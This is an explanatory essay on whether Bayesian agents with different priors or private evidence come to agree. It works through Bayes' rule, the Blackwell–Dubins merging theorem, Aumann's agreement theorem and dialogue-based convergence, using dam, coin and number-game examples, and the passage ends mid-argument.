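# Can shared evidence remove disagreement between agents with different priors?

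## Priors, evidence and what counts as agreement

Statisticians, economists and philosophers have long asked whether agents with different starting opinions can come to agree. An agent here is anyone or anything whose opinions take the form of probabilities, such as a juror, a central bank or a computer program. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence in question, and its *posterior* is the set it holds after taking that evidence into account. Researchers have studied when the posteriors of two agents with different priors come together after the agents look at the same evidence or tell each other what they think. The answer depends on who has seen what and, less obviously, on what counts as agreement.

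Most of this research assumes that agents revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which goes back to an essay by Thomas Bayes published posthumously in 1764.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75% means odds of 3, or 3 to 1, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

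Evidence comes in through the *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Updating is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American mortality figures. Of the 275 million Americans alive on the first day of 2000, about 2.4 million died during the year, so the prior probability that a randomly chosen one died is 0.87%. If we then learn that this person was at least 75, the probability rises to 8.2%. About 57% of those who died were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Death is still unlikely despite this fairly strong evidence because the prior was so low.

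In this scheme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the likelihood ratios carry "the full import of the evidence", and the result otherwise depends only on the prior odds. When observations are independent under each hypothesis, their likelihood ratios multiply, so three such tests with a ratio of 10 each have the same effect as one test with a ratio of 1,000.

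### The factor that shared evidence leaves alone

Two engineers, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether a dam will hold in the next major flood. Alice thinks the probability that it will hold is 10%, and Bob thinks it is 90%. Both then read an inspection report whose findings are 1,000 times more probable if the dam will hold than if it will fail. Later they read a second report, independent of the first and equally strong.

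| | Alice | Bob | Bob's odds divided by Alice's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 10% (odds 1/9) | 90% (odds 9) | 81 |
| After one report | 99.1% (odds 111) | 99.99% (odds 9,000) | 81 |
| After two reports | 99.9991% (odds 111,111) | 99.99999% (odds 9,000,000) | 81 |

Measured in percentage points, one report nearly eliminates the disagreement, shrinking the gap from 80 points to less than one. The ratio of Bob's odds to Alice's, shown in the last column, stays at 81 however many reports they share, because each report multiplies both odds by the same number. To reach Bob's current probability, Alice would need to see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 that Bob does not see.

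This disagreement is often harmless. If the town will have its summer fair below the dam as long as the dam is at least 95% likely to hold, Alice and Bob both vote for the fair after one report. But the disagreement matters when a decision depends on the small probability that the dam will fail. Alice now puts that probability at about 1 in 112, and Bob puts it at 1 in 9,001. If a failure would do a billion dollars of damage, Alice's expected loss is about $8.9 million and Bob's is about $111,000, so only Alice would think it worth paying $1 million for a repair that is sure to prevent the failure.

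They could also bet. A ticket that pays $1,000 if the dam fails is worth $8.92 to Alice and 11 cents to Bob. If he sells it to her for $2, both will expect to gain, even though both think the dam is almost certainly safe. More shared evidence shrinks the sums. After the second report, the expected losses are about $9,000 and $111, and neither engineer would pay for the repair. So the factor of 81 matters when the stakes are large compared with the remaining doubt, as they usually are with rare disasters.

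All this assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the likelihoods, meaning the probability of the findings if the dam will hold and if it will fail. People with very different priors can often agree on these, because a hypothesis may logically entail the evidence or there may be known frequencies to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists often design experiments so that the likelihoods are known in one of these ways. Any remaining disagreement then comes from the priors.

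When "the hypothesis is false" covers several possibilities, shared evidence can move two agents apart even if they start with the same probability for the hypothesis and agree on how likely the evidence is under each possibility. In a murder puzzle from the beginner's guide *Bayes' rule, odds form*, Reverend Green would have used a wrench with probability 60%, Mrs. White with probability 90% and Colonel Mustard with probability 30%. Suppose two detectives accept these figures and both think it 50% likely that Green did it, but the first gives White 40% and Mustard 10%, while the second gives White 10% and Mustard 40%. When the weapon turns out to be a wrench, the first detective's probability for Green falls to 43% and the second's rises to 59%, because "not Green" mostly meant White to the first and Mustard to the second. For any two named suspects, though, the ratio between the detectives'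 odds stays constant. The second detective's odds on Green against White were four times the first's before the wrench turned up, and they are still four times as high afterwards.

### Measuring the distance between two opinions

Odds compare opinions about one hypothesis at a time. For a whole set of probabilities, the usual measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between two agents' probabilities for any single event. If the agents have probabilities P and Q, this is the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. The distance is 0 when the agents agree about everything and 1 when one agent is certain of an event to which the other gives probability 0.

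Suppose Alice and Bob forecast next spring's river level, which can be low, normal or high.

| | Low | Normal | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Bob | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Bob minus Alice | +10 | +15 | −25 |

An event can be one outcome or several together, such as "low or normal". The largest gap between Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any event can be found by adding up the differences for the outcomes to which Bob gives more probability than Alice does. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) prove this for any finite list of outcomes in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Here Bob gives more probability than Alice to "low" and "normal". He gives them 80% together and she gives them 55%, so the distance is 0.25. Dropping either outcome from the event would narrow the gap, and so would adding "high".

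In the dam example, the total variation distance falls from 0.80 to less than 0.01 after the first report, while the odds factor stays at 81. Both are valid measures of disagreement. When mathematicians in this field prove that opinions "merge", they mean that the total variation distance goes to zero, which can happen even if the agents' betting odds never get any closer.

### Agreement about what?

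Agreement between two agents can mean that they make the same forecasts of what they will observe, hold the same views on whatever lies behind the observations, or just quote the same numbers to each other. They can agree in one of these senses without agreeing in the others.

Forecasts are the easiest to bring together, but agents can agree closely about the near future while still disagreeing about the distant future. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with computer simulations, has a skeptic and an optimist watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. Before the first toss, the skeptic gives heads 11% and the optimist gives it 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 63.5% and 64.7%, close enough for almost any purpose. Yet the total variation distance between their views of the entire future, which is the largest difference between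 their probabilities for any single event, has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. They differ by about that much on whether heads will make up more than about 64.1% of tosses in the very long run, which the skeptic gives roughly 38% and the optimist roughly 62%. That gap also closes with enough further tosses.

The coin's bias is an example of a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, uses a coin to distinguish learning the bias from agreeing about future flips. For a coin, the two eventually go together, because different biases produce different long-run frequencies of heads. However, two accountants who see only a shop's daily takings may come to forecast tomorrow's takings equally well while one believes that the shop has a few rich customers and the other that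 it has many poor ones. If both explanations fit every possible run of takings equally well, more days of data will never show which is right. Statisticians call a hypothesis *identified* when unlimited evidence would distinguish it from every rival, so neither accountant's hypothesis is identified.

Agents may also hear only the probabilities that they each state. In an example adapted slightly from Liang, someone draws a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. Ann learns only whether the number is in the lower or the upper half, and Ben learns only whether it is odd or even. Suppose the number is 1, and each is asked how probable it is that the number is either 1 or 4. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so she says 50%. Ben knows that it is 1 or 3, so he also says 50%. They agree, but hearing each other's figure tells them nothing new, since each would have said 50% whatever the number was.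 If they had shared what they knew about the number instead, they would both have been certain that it was 1.

### Evidence that both see and evidence that only one has

Alice and Bob have *shared* evidence because they have the same reports, while Ann and Ben have *private* evidence. In the standard model of private evidence, which Liang sets out, each agent knows what the other might have learned but not what the other did learn. Ann knows that someone told Ben either "odd" or "even", but not which.

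How an agent should respond to another's opinion depends on this difference. If Bob has read only what Alice has read, and she knows his prior, she could have worked out his 99.99% herself, so hearing it gives her no reason to change her own opinion unless she suspects that his prior reflects something he knows and she doesn't. If Bob has also been inside the dam, his 99.99% is a clue to what he saw there. Stating an opinion therefore shares private evidence but loses some of the information, as Ann and Ben found.

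Shared evidence also needs a careful definition. An agent can't use Bayes' rule to update on something to which it gave probability zero, so Nielsen and Stewart count one agent as sharing evidence with another only if the second gives positive probability to everything the first thinks it might observe. Bayes' rule also applies only when an agent becomes certain of the evidence it sees. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought evidence was often too vague for that, and proposed a more general rule for experiences that only make something more or less probable. Nielsen and Stewart remark that what it means to share evidence is then a subtle question.

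As QuantEcon points out, one of the best-known theorems on agreement concerns agents who have different priors but see the same evidence, while another concerns agents who share a prior but see different evidence.

### Three views

If two agents start with different priors but neither rules out what the other thinks possible, their probabilities for future events will converge as they observe more of the same data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved this result, known as the merging theorem, in 1962. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 (quoted by Nielsen and Stewart) that this "approximate merging of initially divergent opinions" is one reason people call empirical research objective.

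Agents have a common prior when all their present beliefs come from updating one probability distribution on what each has learned. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. More precisely, if their posteriors for the event are common knowledge (both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), then those posteriors are equal.

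Nielsen and Stewart argue that two ideally rational agents can see the same endless stream of evidence and never agree, and that they may even *polarize*, meaning the evidence moves them further apart. In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2025) works out which kinds of public information can keep Bayesian agents polarized on several issues at once.

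## The case that shared evidence brings opinions together

The American statistician Leonard Savage treated a probability as a personal opinion. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he required only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, so two rational people could start with almost any opinions. Critics found this too subjective for science. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, quotes Savage's summary of their complaint, that scientists look for what is probably true "by criteria on which all reasonable men agree". Savage answered that people who see enough of the same evidence will end up with similar opinions anyway.

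Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, remarked in 1938 that "scientific disagreements tend to disappear" as new data accumulate, a line that Vovk (2023) uses as the epigraph to *Convergence of opinions*. By the 1960s the remark had become a standard defense of Bayesian statistics. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions with the clarity and sharpness of its results". Edwards, Lindman and Savage likewise argue that researchers who begin with prejudices can still do objective work, provided that the evidence outweighs the prejudices. The amount of evidence required can be calculated.

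### How quickly evidence overcomes a low prior

Savage's original result covers repeated independent observations, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the simplest case, the coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Suppose the 60% hypothesis is true, but a doubter gives it only a one-in-a-million chance.

Each head is 1.5 times as probable under the 60% hypothesis as under the 40% one, so it multiplies the doubter's odds by 1.5. Each tail divides them by 1.5. Statisticians usually take logarithms here, because adding is easier than multiplying, and they call the unit of the natural logarithm a nat. A head adds 0.405 nats to the logarithm of the odds and a tail takes away the same amount, so the average gain per toss is

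0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 ≈ 0.081 nats.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, a standard measure of how quickly data distinguish them. A probability of one in a million corresponds to log odds of −13.8, and 13.8 divided by 0.081 is about 170, so after that many tosses the doubter should think the 60% hypothesis about as likely as not. Another 170 tosses should bring the odds to about a million to one in its favor.

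These are averages. After 170 tosses, ordinary variation in the number of heads can easily leave the odds 100 times higher or lower than even. But the average gain grows faster than this variation, and after 500 tosses there is only about a 0.15% chance that the doubter still thinks the true hypothesis less likely than not.

| Prior probability of the true hypothesis | Tosses to reach even odds, 60% against 40% | Tosses to reach even odds, 51% against 49% |
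|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 85 | 8,600 |
| One in a million | 170 | 17,300 |
| One in a billion | 256 | 25,900 |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller adds only 85 tosses in the first case. The similarity of the hypotheses matters far more. Telling 51% from 49% takes about 100 times as many tosses as telling 60% from 40%. If the doubter had given the true hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, no number of tosses would help, because zero times anything is zero.

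A second agent, the believer, starts by giving the 60% hypothesis a probability of 999,999 in a million. The believer's odds on it start at a trillion times the doubter's and stay there, just as Bob's odds on the dam stayed at 81 times Alice's. But after 340 tosses, both will typically put the probability of heads on the next toss within a millionth of 60%.

The same reasoning works for any finite list of hypotheses that give different probabilities to the observations. By the law of large numbers, evidence for the true hypothesis over each rival accumulates at a steady average rate, so the probability of every rival approaches zero. With probability 1, everyone who initially gave the true hypothesis a positive probability therefore becomes nearly certain of it, and their opinions come to agree.

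It seems odd that Savage relies on a coin's "true" bias, since a true bias looks like an objective probability and he did not want to assume any. As Nielsen notes, Savage could appeal to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which shows that someone who thinks the order of heads and tails makes no difference will have exactly the same probabilities as someone who believes in an unknown bias. Savage could then treat talk of the bias as a convenient way to describe the first person's opinions.

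### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Most evidence is unlike coin tosses. Observations can depend on earlier ones, as today's weather depends on yesterday's, and often nobody has a list of hypotheses that is sure to include the truth. Blackwell and Dubins dealt with both problems in the paper that contains their merging theorem. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up their result: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

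"Not too opinionated" has an exact meaning. A prior Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to a prior P when Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. In that case, Zaffora Blando calls the agent with prior Q "at least as dogmatic" as the agent with prior P. Any event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, but the reverse need not hold.

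The theorem concerns two agents who watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule:

*If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with Q-probability 1 the total variation distance between the two agents' posteriors for the entire future goes to zero.*

"With Q-probability 1" means that the agent with prior Q is certain of it in advance. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent with prior P is certain too. An example adapted from Zaffora Blando shows why. Carol is sure that a coin is fair. Dan thinks there is a 25% chance that it is fair and a 75% chance that it lands heads only a third of the time. Dan gives every event at least a quarter of the probability Carol gives it, so Carol's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Dan's. The reverse does not hold, because Dan gives a 75% probability to the proportion of heads being one third in the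 long run, and Carol gives that probability zero.

The total variation distance between their views of the future always equals Dan's current probability that the coin is biased, which starts at 0.75. If the coin is fair, Dan learns this, and the distance typically drops below 0.01 within about 100 tosses. If it is biased, Dan learns that too, but Carol keeps expecting heads half the time, and the distance rises toward 1. Carol is therefore certain that their views will merge, while Dan gives this a probability of only 0.25.

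For both agents to expect agreement, absolute continuity must hold in both directions, meaning that they give probability zero to exactly the same events. Blackwell and Dubins concluded that two such agents are "certain that after a sufficiently large finite number of observations" their opinions will become close and stay close. Critics have asked how much agents' certainty about their own future agreement matters, and whether rational agents must give probability zero to the same events in the first place.

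The condition is easy to check for coin-like processes. Savage pointed out to Blackwell and Dubins that if the observations are independent once the bias is known, two priors over sequences are absolutely continuous exactly when the agents' priors over the bias are. QuantEcon's skeptic and optimist both spread their priors over every possible bias, so each can be certain that their opinions will merge.

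One of the two priors can also stand for the real process that generates the data. Zaffora Blando explains that if an agent gives positive probability to everything that has a positive chance of happening, the agent's forecasts will merge with the true chances. For example, if Carol and Dan's coin is fair, Carol's opinion is true and Dan learns it.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir discovered the theorem independently and published it in 1982. According to Nielsen, they presented the long-run case for Bayesian learning as two claims, which together let agents expect to agree and to be right. The first is convergence to the truth, which means each agent is certain that the probability of any given statement the observations would settle will go to 1 if the statement is true and to 0 if it is false. The second is merging, which means two agents' opinions come together on all such statements at once.

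Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, report a result that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published in 1994: absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient for merging. Vovk does without absolute continuity by asking a slightly different question. He imagines a gambler who bets at the odds each of two forecasters announces and never risks more than a fixed stake. Either the gambler can win unlimited money from at least one forecaster, which discredits that forecaster, or the two sets of forecasts converge in total variation.

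Zaffora Blando considers agents whose priors a computer program could calculate. For such an agent, a data stream counts as random if it passes every statistical test of a certain kind that a program could apply. A random stream is unpredictable from one observation to the next but still obeys statistical laws, such as a stable long-run share of heads in coin tosses. She proves that if every stream that is random by one agent's prior is also random by the other's, the second agent's opinions will almost surely merge with the first's. This holds for all but one of the main definitions of randomness. Two such agents can therefore expect to agree if they share a view of what kinds of regularity the world contains, even if their probabilities otherwise differ greatly.

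### How the proof works

The proof, which QuantEcon gives in full, tracks a ratio Z, which is Q's prior probability for the data seen so far divided by P's. Before any data arrive, Z is 1.

First, the agent with prior P expects Z to stay the same on average. Let Q be Carol's prior and P be Dan's. Carol gives heads on the first toss a probability of 50%, and Dan gives it 37.5%. A head would therefore move Z from 1 to 50/37.5, or 4/3, and a tail would move it to 50/62.5, or 0.8. Dan's expected value for Z after the toss is 0.375 × 4/3 + 0.625 × 0.8 = 1, the same as before the toss. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. A gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets is another example.

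Second, Z converges to a limit. It can never fall below zero, and the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale with a lower bound converges with probability 1. If Z kept swinging between 1 and 2 for ever, a gambler who bought at 1 and sold at 2 each time would expect to make unlimited profits from fair bets, which is impossible.

Third, the limit is informative. Absolute continuity guarantees that Z approaches the ratio of the two priors over infinite sequences, and that the agent with prior Q is certain this limit is above zero. Without absolute continuity, Z can still settle, but it may settle at zero for every sequence P expects, and then it provides no information about the future.

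Fourth, a settled Z squeezes the two forecasts together. If Z is now at some value and will end up at Z∞, the ratio of Q's current probability for the rest of the sequence to P's is Z∞/Z. When Z has almost stopped moving, this ratio is close to 1 for nearly every continuation that either agent expects. In symbols,

distance = (P's current expectation of |Z∞ − Z|) ÷ 2Z.

The top of this fraction goes to zero while the bottom goes to a positive number, so the distance goes to zero.

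In Carol and Dan's case, Z goes to 4 if the coin is fair and to 0 if it is biased. The limit of 4 means that Carol's prior gave the observed sequence four times as much probability as Dan's did, and no later toss will change that. Merging only requires Z to stop changing, so two agents can agree about the future even if their odds still differ by a fixed factor, like the 81 in the dam example.

The agents have to see the data because, as Blackwell and Dubins warned, the passage of time alone does not bring opinions together. If Carol and Dan never see the tosses, their opinions about everything after the millionth toss will be as far apart as their opinions about the whole sequence were at the start, at a distance of 0.75.

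Not every new observation has to bring opinions closer. In an example adapted from QuantEcon, someone draws one of five numbered balls. One agent gives each ball a 20% chance. The other gives ball 1 no chance, balls 2 to 4 20% each and ball 5 40%. The distance between their opinions is 0.20. They will first learn only whether the number is below 3. The first agent expects the distance to be 0.30 afterwards, and the second expects 0.23, so both expect the news to increase their disagreement. The second agent is still certain that learning the exact number later will end it.

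The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and convergence can be slow. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins with biases drawn at random from the skeptic's prior. The average distance between the skeptic and the optimist was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The distance fell most slowly for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given such coins almost no probability.

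### Agreeing about the near future

After 600 tosses of the coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the skeptic and the optimist nearly agreed about the next toss. By QuantEcon's approximate formula, it would take about 340,000 tosses to bring the distance between their views of the entire future down to 0.01. Many decisions depend only on the next few observations, so it is useful to have a separate name for agreement about the near future, which is easier to reach.

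Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in a discussion paper that became their 1994 article *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, studied several kinds of merging to learn when players in an endless game, or firms and households in a changing economy, would settle into equilibrium. Someone who discounts future payoffs cares mostly about the next few rounds. In *weak merging*, the agents' forecasts of the next few observations come together, though their views of the distant future may not.

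One kind can occur without any of the other. Bob is sure that a coin is fair. Alice has no idea what its bias is, so she spreads her prior evenly over every value from 0 to 1. After n tosses with k heads, her probability for heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin is fair, her forecast converges to Bob's 50%.

Suppose 10,000 tosses have produced exactly 5,000 heads. Alice and Bob now both give heads exactly a 50% chance on the next toss, but they disagree about whether heads will make up between 49.9% and 50.1% of the next million tosses. Bob gives that a 95% chance, and Alice gives it about 16%. She knows the bias is near one half, but it could easily be 49.6% or 50.3%, and a million tosses would show the difference. With more tosses, they will come to agree on that question, but they will then disagree on a question about the next billion tosses.

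The distance between their opinions about the infinite sequence is 1 and never shrinks. Bob is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly one half. Alice gives that probability zero, even after any finite number of tosses, because she spreads her opinion over a continuous range in which no single value has any weight. Bob's prior is therefore not absolutely continuous with respect to hers. If Alice had put a millionth of her prior on "exactly fair" and spread the rest, the theorem would apply and her views would merge with Bob's if he is right. However, even if heads and tails came out exactly equal, she would need about 1.6 trillion tosses before she thought it as likely as not that the coin was exactly fair, compared with 170 tosses for the doubter with two well-separated hypotheses. She would need so many because biases very close to one half would explain the data almost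 as well.

Weak merging can happen without merging even when nobody is certain of an exact bias. In another QuantEcon example, two forecasters predict a daily measurement that varies independently around an average with a standard deviation of 1. One expects an average of 0 every day, and the other expects 2/√m on day m. By day 10,000 the expected averages are only 0.02 apart, and the forecasters' probabilities for any event involving that day's measurement differ by less than one percentage point. But the total variation distance over the entire future is still 1, because the squares of the daily gaps add up to infinity and the remaining days contain enough evidence to decide between the forecasters for certain. If the second forecaster had expected 2/m instead, the squares would have a finite sum and the two would merge. The test of whether the sum is finite comes from a theorem Shizuo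 Kakutani published in 1948.

Weak merging requires less initial agreement. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that forecasts of the near future can converge without absolute continuity. That would be enough for a bookmaker who settles every bet the next day, but Alice and Bob could still lose a lot of money to each other on bets about the very long run.

### When the evidence itself is uncertain

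So far the agents have seen each observation clearly. Suppose instead that Dan sees the first toss in poor light and comes away 80% confident that it was heads. By Jeffrey's rule, his new probability for any claim A is

P(A given heads) × 80% + P(A given tails) × 20%.

If he had seen heads clearly, his probability that the coin is fair would have risen from 25% to 33%. If he had seen tails clearly, it would have fallen to 20%. The weighted average of 33% and 20% is 31%.

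*Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to this kind of learning when the uncertain evidence is "solid". Solid evidence fixes the probability of the observation regardless of earlier opinions, so Carol and Dan would both leave the dim room 80% confident of heads. When the evidence is "fluid", their earlier opinions affect how they read it. If the glimpse multiplies each agent's odds on heads by 4, Carol goes from 50% to 80%, but Dan goes from 37.5% to 71%. They now disagree about what they saw as well as about the coin. Huttegger finds that opinions generally fail to merge when the evidence is fluid.

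Even solid evidence brings opinions together only under some extra conditions, which Stewart and Nielsen set out. One prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, as before. The agents must also expect their future probabilities for the observations to equal their present ones on average, so that nobody can predict which way they will change their mind. Finally, updating must not inflate small probabilities too much: for any threshold, however low, the probability of any event that starts out improbable enough must stay below that threshold at every later stage.

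Nielsen shows that ordinary updating on evidence learned with certainty meets the last condition only if the propositions learned do not have arbitrarily small prior probabilities. An agent who sees every toss of a fair coin with certainty fails the condition, because the prior probability of the exact sequence observed halves with each toss. Huttegger's result therefore suits evidence that remains uncertain, while the original theorem covers evidence learned with certainty.

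Blurred evidence also has a weaker effect. Clear evidence makes both agents certain of the truth about anything the observations would settle, whereas blurred evidence only leads them to a shared, stable opinion, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms called "maximally informed". They might, for example, both become 80% confident of some claim and stay there.

Stewart and Nielsen extend this from pairs of agents to sets of priors. They begin with finitely many priors that all rule out the same things, and add every weighted average of them. Under Huttegger's conditions, all the opinions in this set merge at a common rate. This is because no two averages can be further apart than the two most distant original priors, so it is enough for the original priors to merge.

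The set can describe one person who can't settle on a number, or a committee whose members disagree. Someone whose probabilities for a claim range from 10% to 90% can expect shared but uncertain evidence to narrow the range toward a single value. For a divided group, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed suspending judgment between the members' opinions and all the averages of them, then inquiring further. Stewart and Nielsen's theorem gives conditions under which Levi's plan works even if the committee never becomes certain of the evidence. The members will all reach the same consensus as long as each one's current opinion is an update of some prior in the group's original set, even if that prior wasn't their own.

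## The case that rational people cannot agree to disagree

In Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem, two people share a prior but have private evidence, unlike Blackwell and Dubins's agents, who all watch the same data. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recall that when they read the theorem as students in 1977, they "couldn't believe the paper, much less figure it out," and neither could their adviser, Kenneth Arrow.

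### Information partitions and common knowledge

Aumann lists the ways the world might be, called states, and for each person groups together the states that the person can't tell apart. Each group is a *cell*, and the cells together form a *partition*, because every state belongs to exactly one cell. In the game with a number from 1 to 4, Ann's cells were {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the lower and upper halves, and Ben's were {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the odd and even numbers. A person knows a fact if it holds in every state of the cell that contains the actual state.

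Two people can both know a fact without it being common knowledge. Suppose the number is now equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9, and the question is whether it is either 3 or 4. Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Ben's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The actual number is 1.

Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 1/2. Each could have predicted the other's answer. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and Ben would say 1/2 in all three cases. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and Ann would say 1/3 in all four, since {4, 5, 6} also contains one of the two numbers in question. So they share a prior but disagree, and both know that they disagree.

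But Ben can't rule out 4. If the number were 4, Ann would know only that it was 4, 5 or 6. She would think it might be 5, in which case Ben would say 0. Ben therefore doesn't know that Ann knows his opinion, so the disagreement is not common knowledge.

A set of states is *self-evident* if, whenever the true state is in the set, Ann and Ben both know that it is. Such a set is a union of Ann's cells and also a union of Ben's cells. A fact is common knowledge when it holds throughout a self-evident set that contains the true state, so we don't have to check each level of "knows that she knows" separately. We can find the smallest such set by starting with Ann's cell, adding every cell of Ben's that overlaps it, then every cell of Ann's that overlaps those, and continuing until there is nothing more to add. Here Ann's cell {1, 2, 3} overlaps Ben's cell {1, 2, 3, 4}, which overlaps Ann's cell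 {4, 5, 6}, and the process continues until the set includes all nine numbers. Ann and Ben therefore have no common knowledge about the number except that it is between 1 and 9.

### Aumann's theorem

*If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.*

For the proof, let M be the smallest self-evident set that contains the true state. Ann's posterior is common knowledge, so it has the same value, q, in each of her cells inside M. These cells fill M without overlapping, so the prior probability of the event given M is a weighted average of her posteriors in them, which is q. The same reasoning with Ben's cells shows that this probability also equals his posterior, r. Since Ann and Ben have the same prior, q = r.

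If Ann and Ben had different priors, the last step would fail, because nothing would make their probabilities for the event given M equal. Alice and Bob's odds on the dam would stay a factor of 81 apart even if they knew each other's opinions completely. Aumann's theorem therefore rules out open disagreement sustained by private evidence alone, but not disagreement that comes from different priors. Whether rational people must share a prior is a separate dispute.

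The same averaging rules out certain bets. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann and Ben each expect to profit from a bet with the other. Averaged over M, their expected profits under the shared prior would then both be positive, which is impossible because whatever one wins the other loses. Economists call such results "no-trade" theorems, and Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, trace them to Aumann's theorem. Alice and Bob could trade their ticket on the dam's failure only because their priors differed. If they had shared a prior, Alice would have taken Bob's eagerness to sell as a clue to what he had seen.

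### How talking produces agreement

People's opinions are seldom common knowledge at first, but can become so through conversation. In a 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described two people who take turns stating their probabilities, each updating on what the other has just said. With the nine numbers, the dialogue goes as follows.

| Speaker | Statement | What the statement reveals |
|---|---|---|
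| Ann | 1/3 | The number is not 7, 8 or 9, or she would have said 0 |
| Ben | 1/2 | It is not 5 or 6, or he would have said 0 |
| Ann | 1/3 | It is not 4, or she would now have said 1 |
| Ben | 1/3 | Nothing new: both know that it is 1, 2 or 3 |

Neither Ann nor Ben learns anything new about the number from the other's opening statement. Ben had already ruled out 7, 8 and 9, and Ann had already ruled out 5 and 6. Ben's 1/2 still matters, because if the number had been 4, Ann would have known only that it was in {4, 5, 6}. His statement would then have let her rule out 5 and 6, and she would have become certain. When she instead repeats 1/3, Ben can rule out 4, and he lowers his own probability to 1/3.

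If there are finitely many states, such a dialogue must end in agreement. Only finitely many states can be ruled out, so eventually a full round of statements rules out none. Both opinions are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Reaching agreement can take a long time, and the discussion may show no visible progress along the way. The 1982 paper shows that two people can repeat their different opinions for any finite number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In 2023, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite list of stated probabilities could begin a rational dialogue, provided that whenever one person says 0 or 1, the other agrees at once. In one of their examples, both speakers say 1/4, repeat it, and then jump to 3/4. Each repetition rules out states in which the speaker would by then have been certain.

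A long, stubborn argument therefore doesn't prove that the speakers are irrational or have different priors. This means that many apparent counterexamples don't refute the theory, but also that the theory predicts almost nothing about any conversation short enough to write down.

### Agreement is not the same as pooling evidence

If Ann and Ben had told each other their cells, they would have known that the number was 1, 2 or 3 and settled on 1/3, just as they did by exchanging probabilities. The two methods don't always lead to the same answer. In the game with four numbers, where the number was 1, both stopped at 50% for "1 or 4" because each would have said 50% from either cell.

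That failure depends on an exact tie. Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 have probabilities of 24%, 25%, 25% and 26% instead of 25% each. Ann now says 49% if the number is in the lower half and 51% if it is in the upper half. Ben hears 49% and concludes that the number is 1 or 2. He already knows that it is odd, so it must be 1, and he says 100%. Changing two of the prior probabilities by one percentage point each moves the final agreement from 50% to 100%. But if Ann rounds to the nearest ten percent, as people effectively do when they say "about even", her statement is useless to Ben again.

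The online essay *Aumann-agreement is common* stresses that people who update on each other's opinions pool their evidence instead of splitting the difference. Suppose Ann and Ben start at even odds on some claim, and each then sees a separate, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both say 80%, so splitting the difference would leave them at 80%. But each can work out from the other's 80% how strong the unseen evidence was, and multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

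### How many messages it takes

If honest people with a common prior must eventually agree, perhaps they fail to because the conversation would take too long. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, set out with that conjecture and ended up refuting it. Suppose Ann and Ben want their opinions to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as measured by their shared prior. If they state their opinions in turn, they will get there after at most

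1/(δε²) messages.

The agents need at most 64 messages to come within 25 percentage points of each other with probability 75%, and at most 1,000 to come within 10 points with probability 90%. These bounds don't depend on how many relevant facts each agent knows.

To see why, take a speaker's opinion, square it, and average the result over all the states, weighted by the prior. Call this average the score. After Ann speaks, Ben knows her opinion as well as his own evidence. In the states where she would say 30%, for example, his new opinion may be higher or lower than hers, but it averages 30%. Numbers scattered around 30% have a higher average square than 30% itself, and the excess is the average squared distance between the two opinions:

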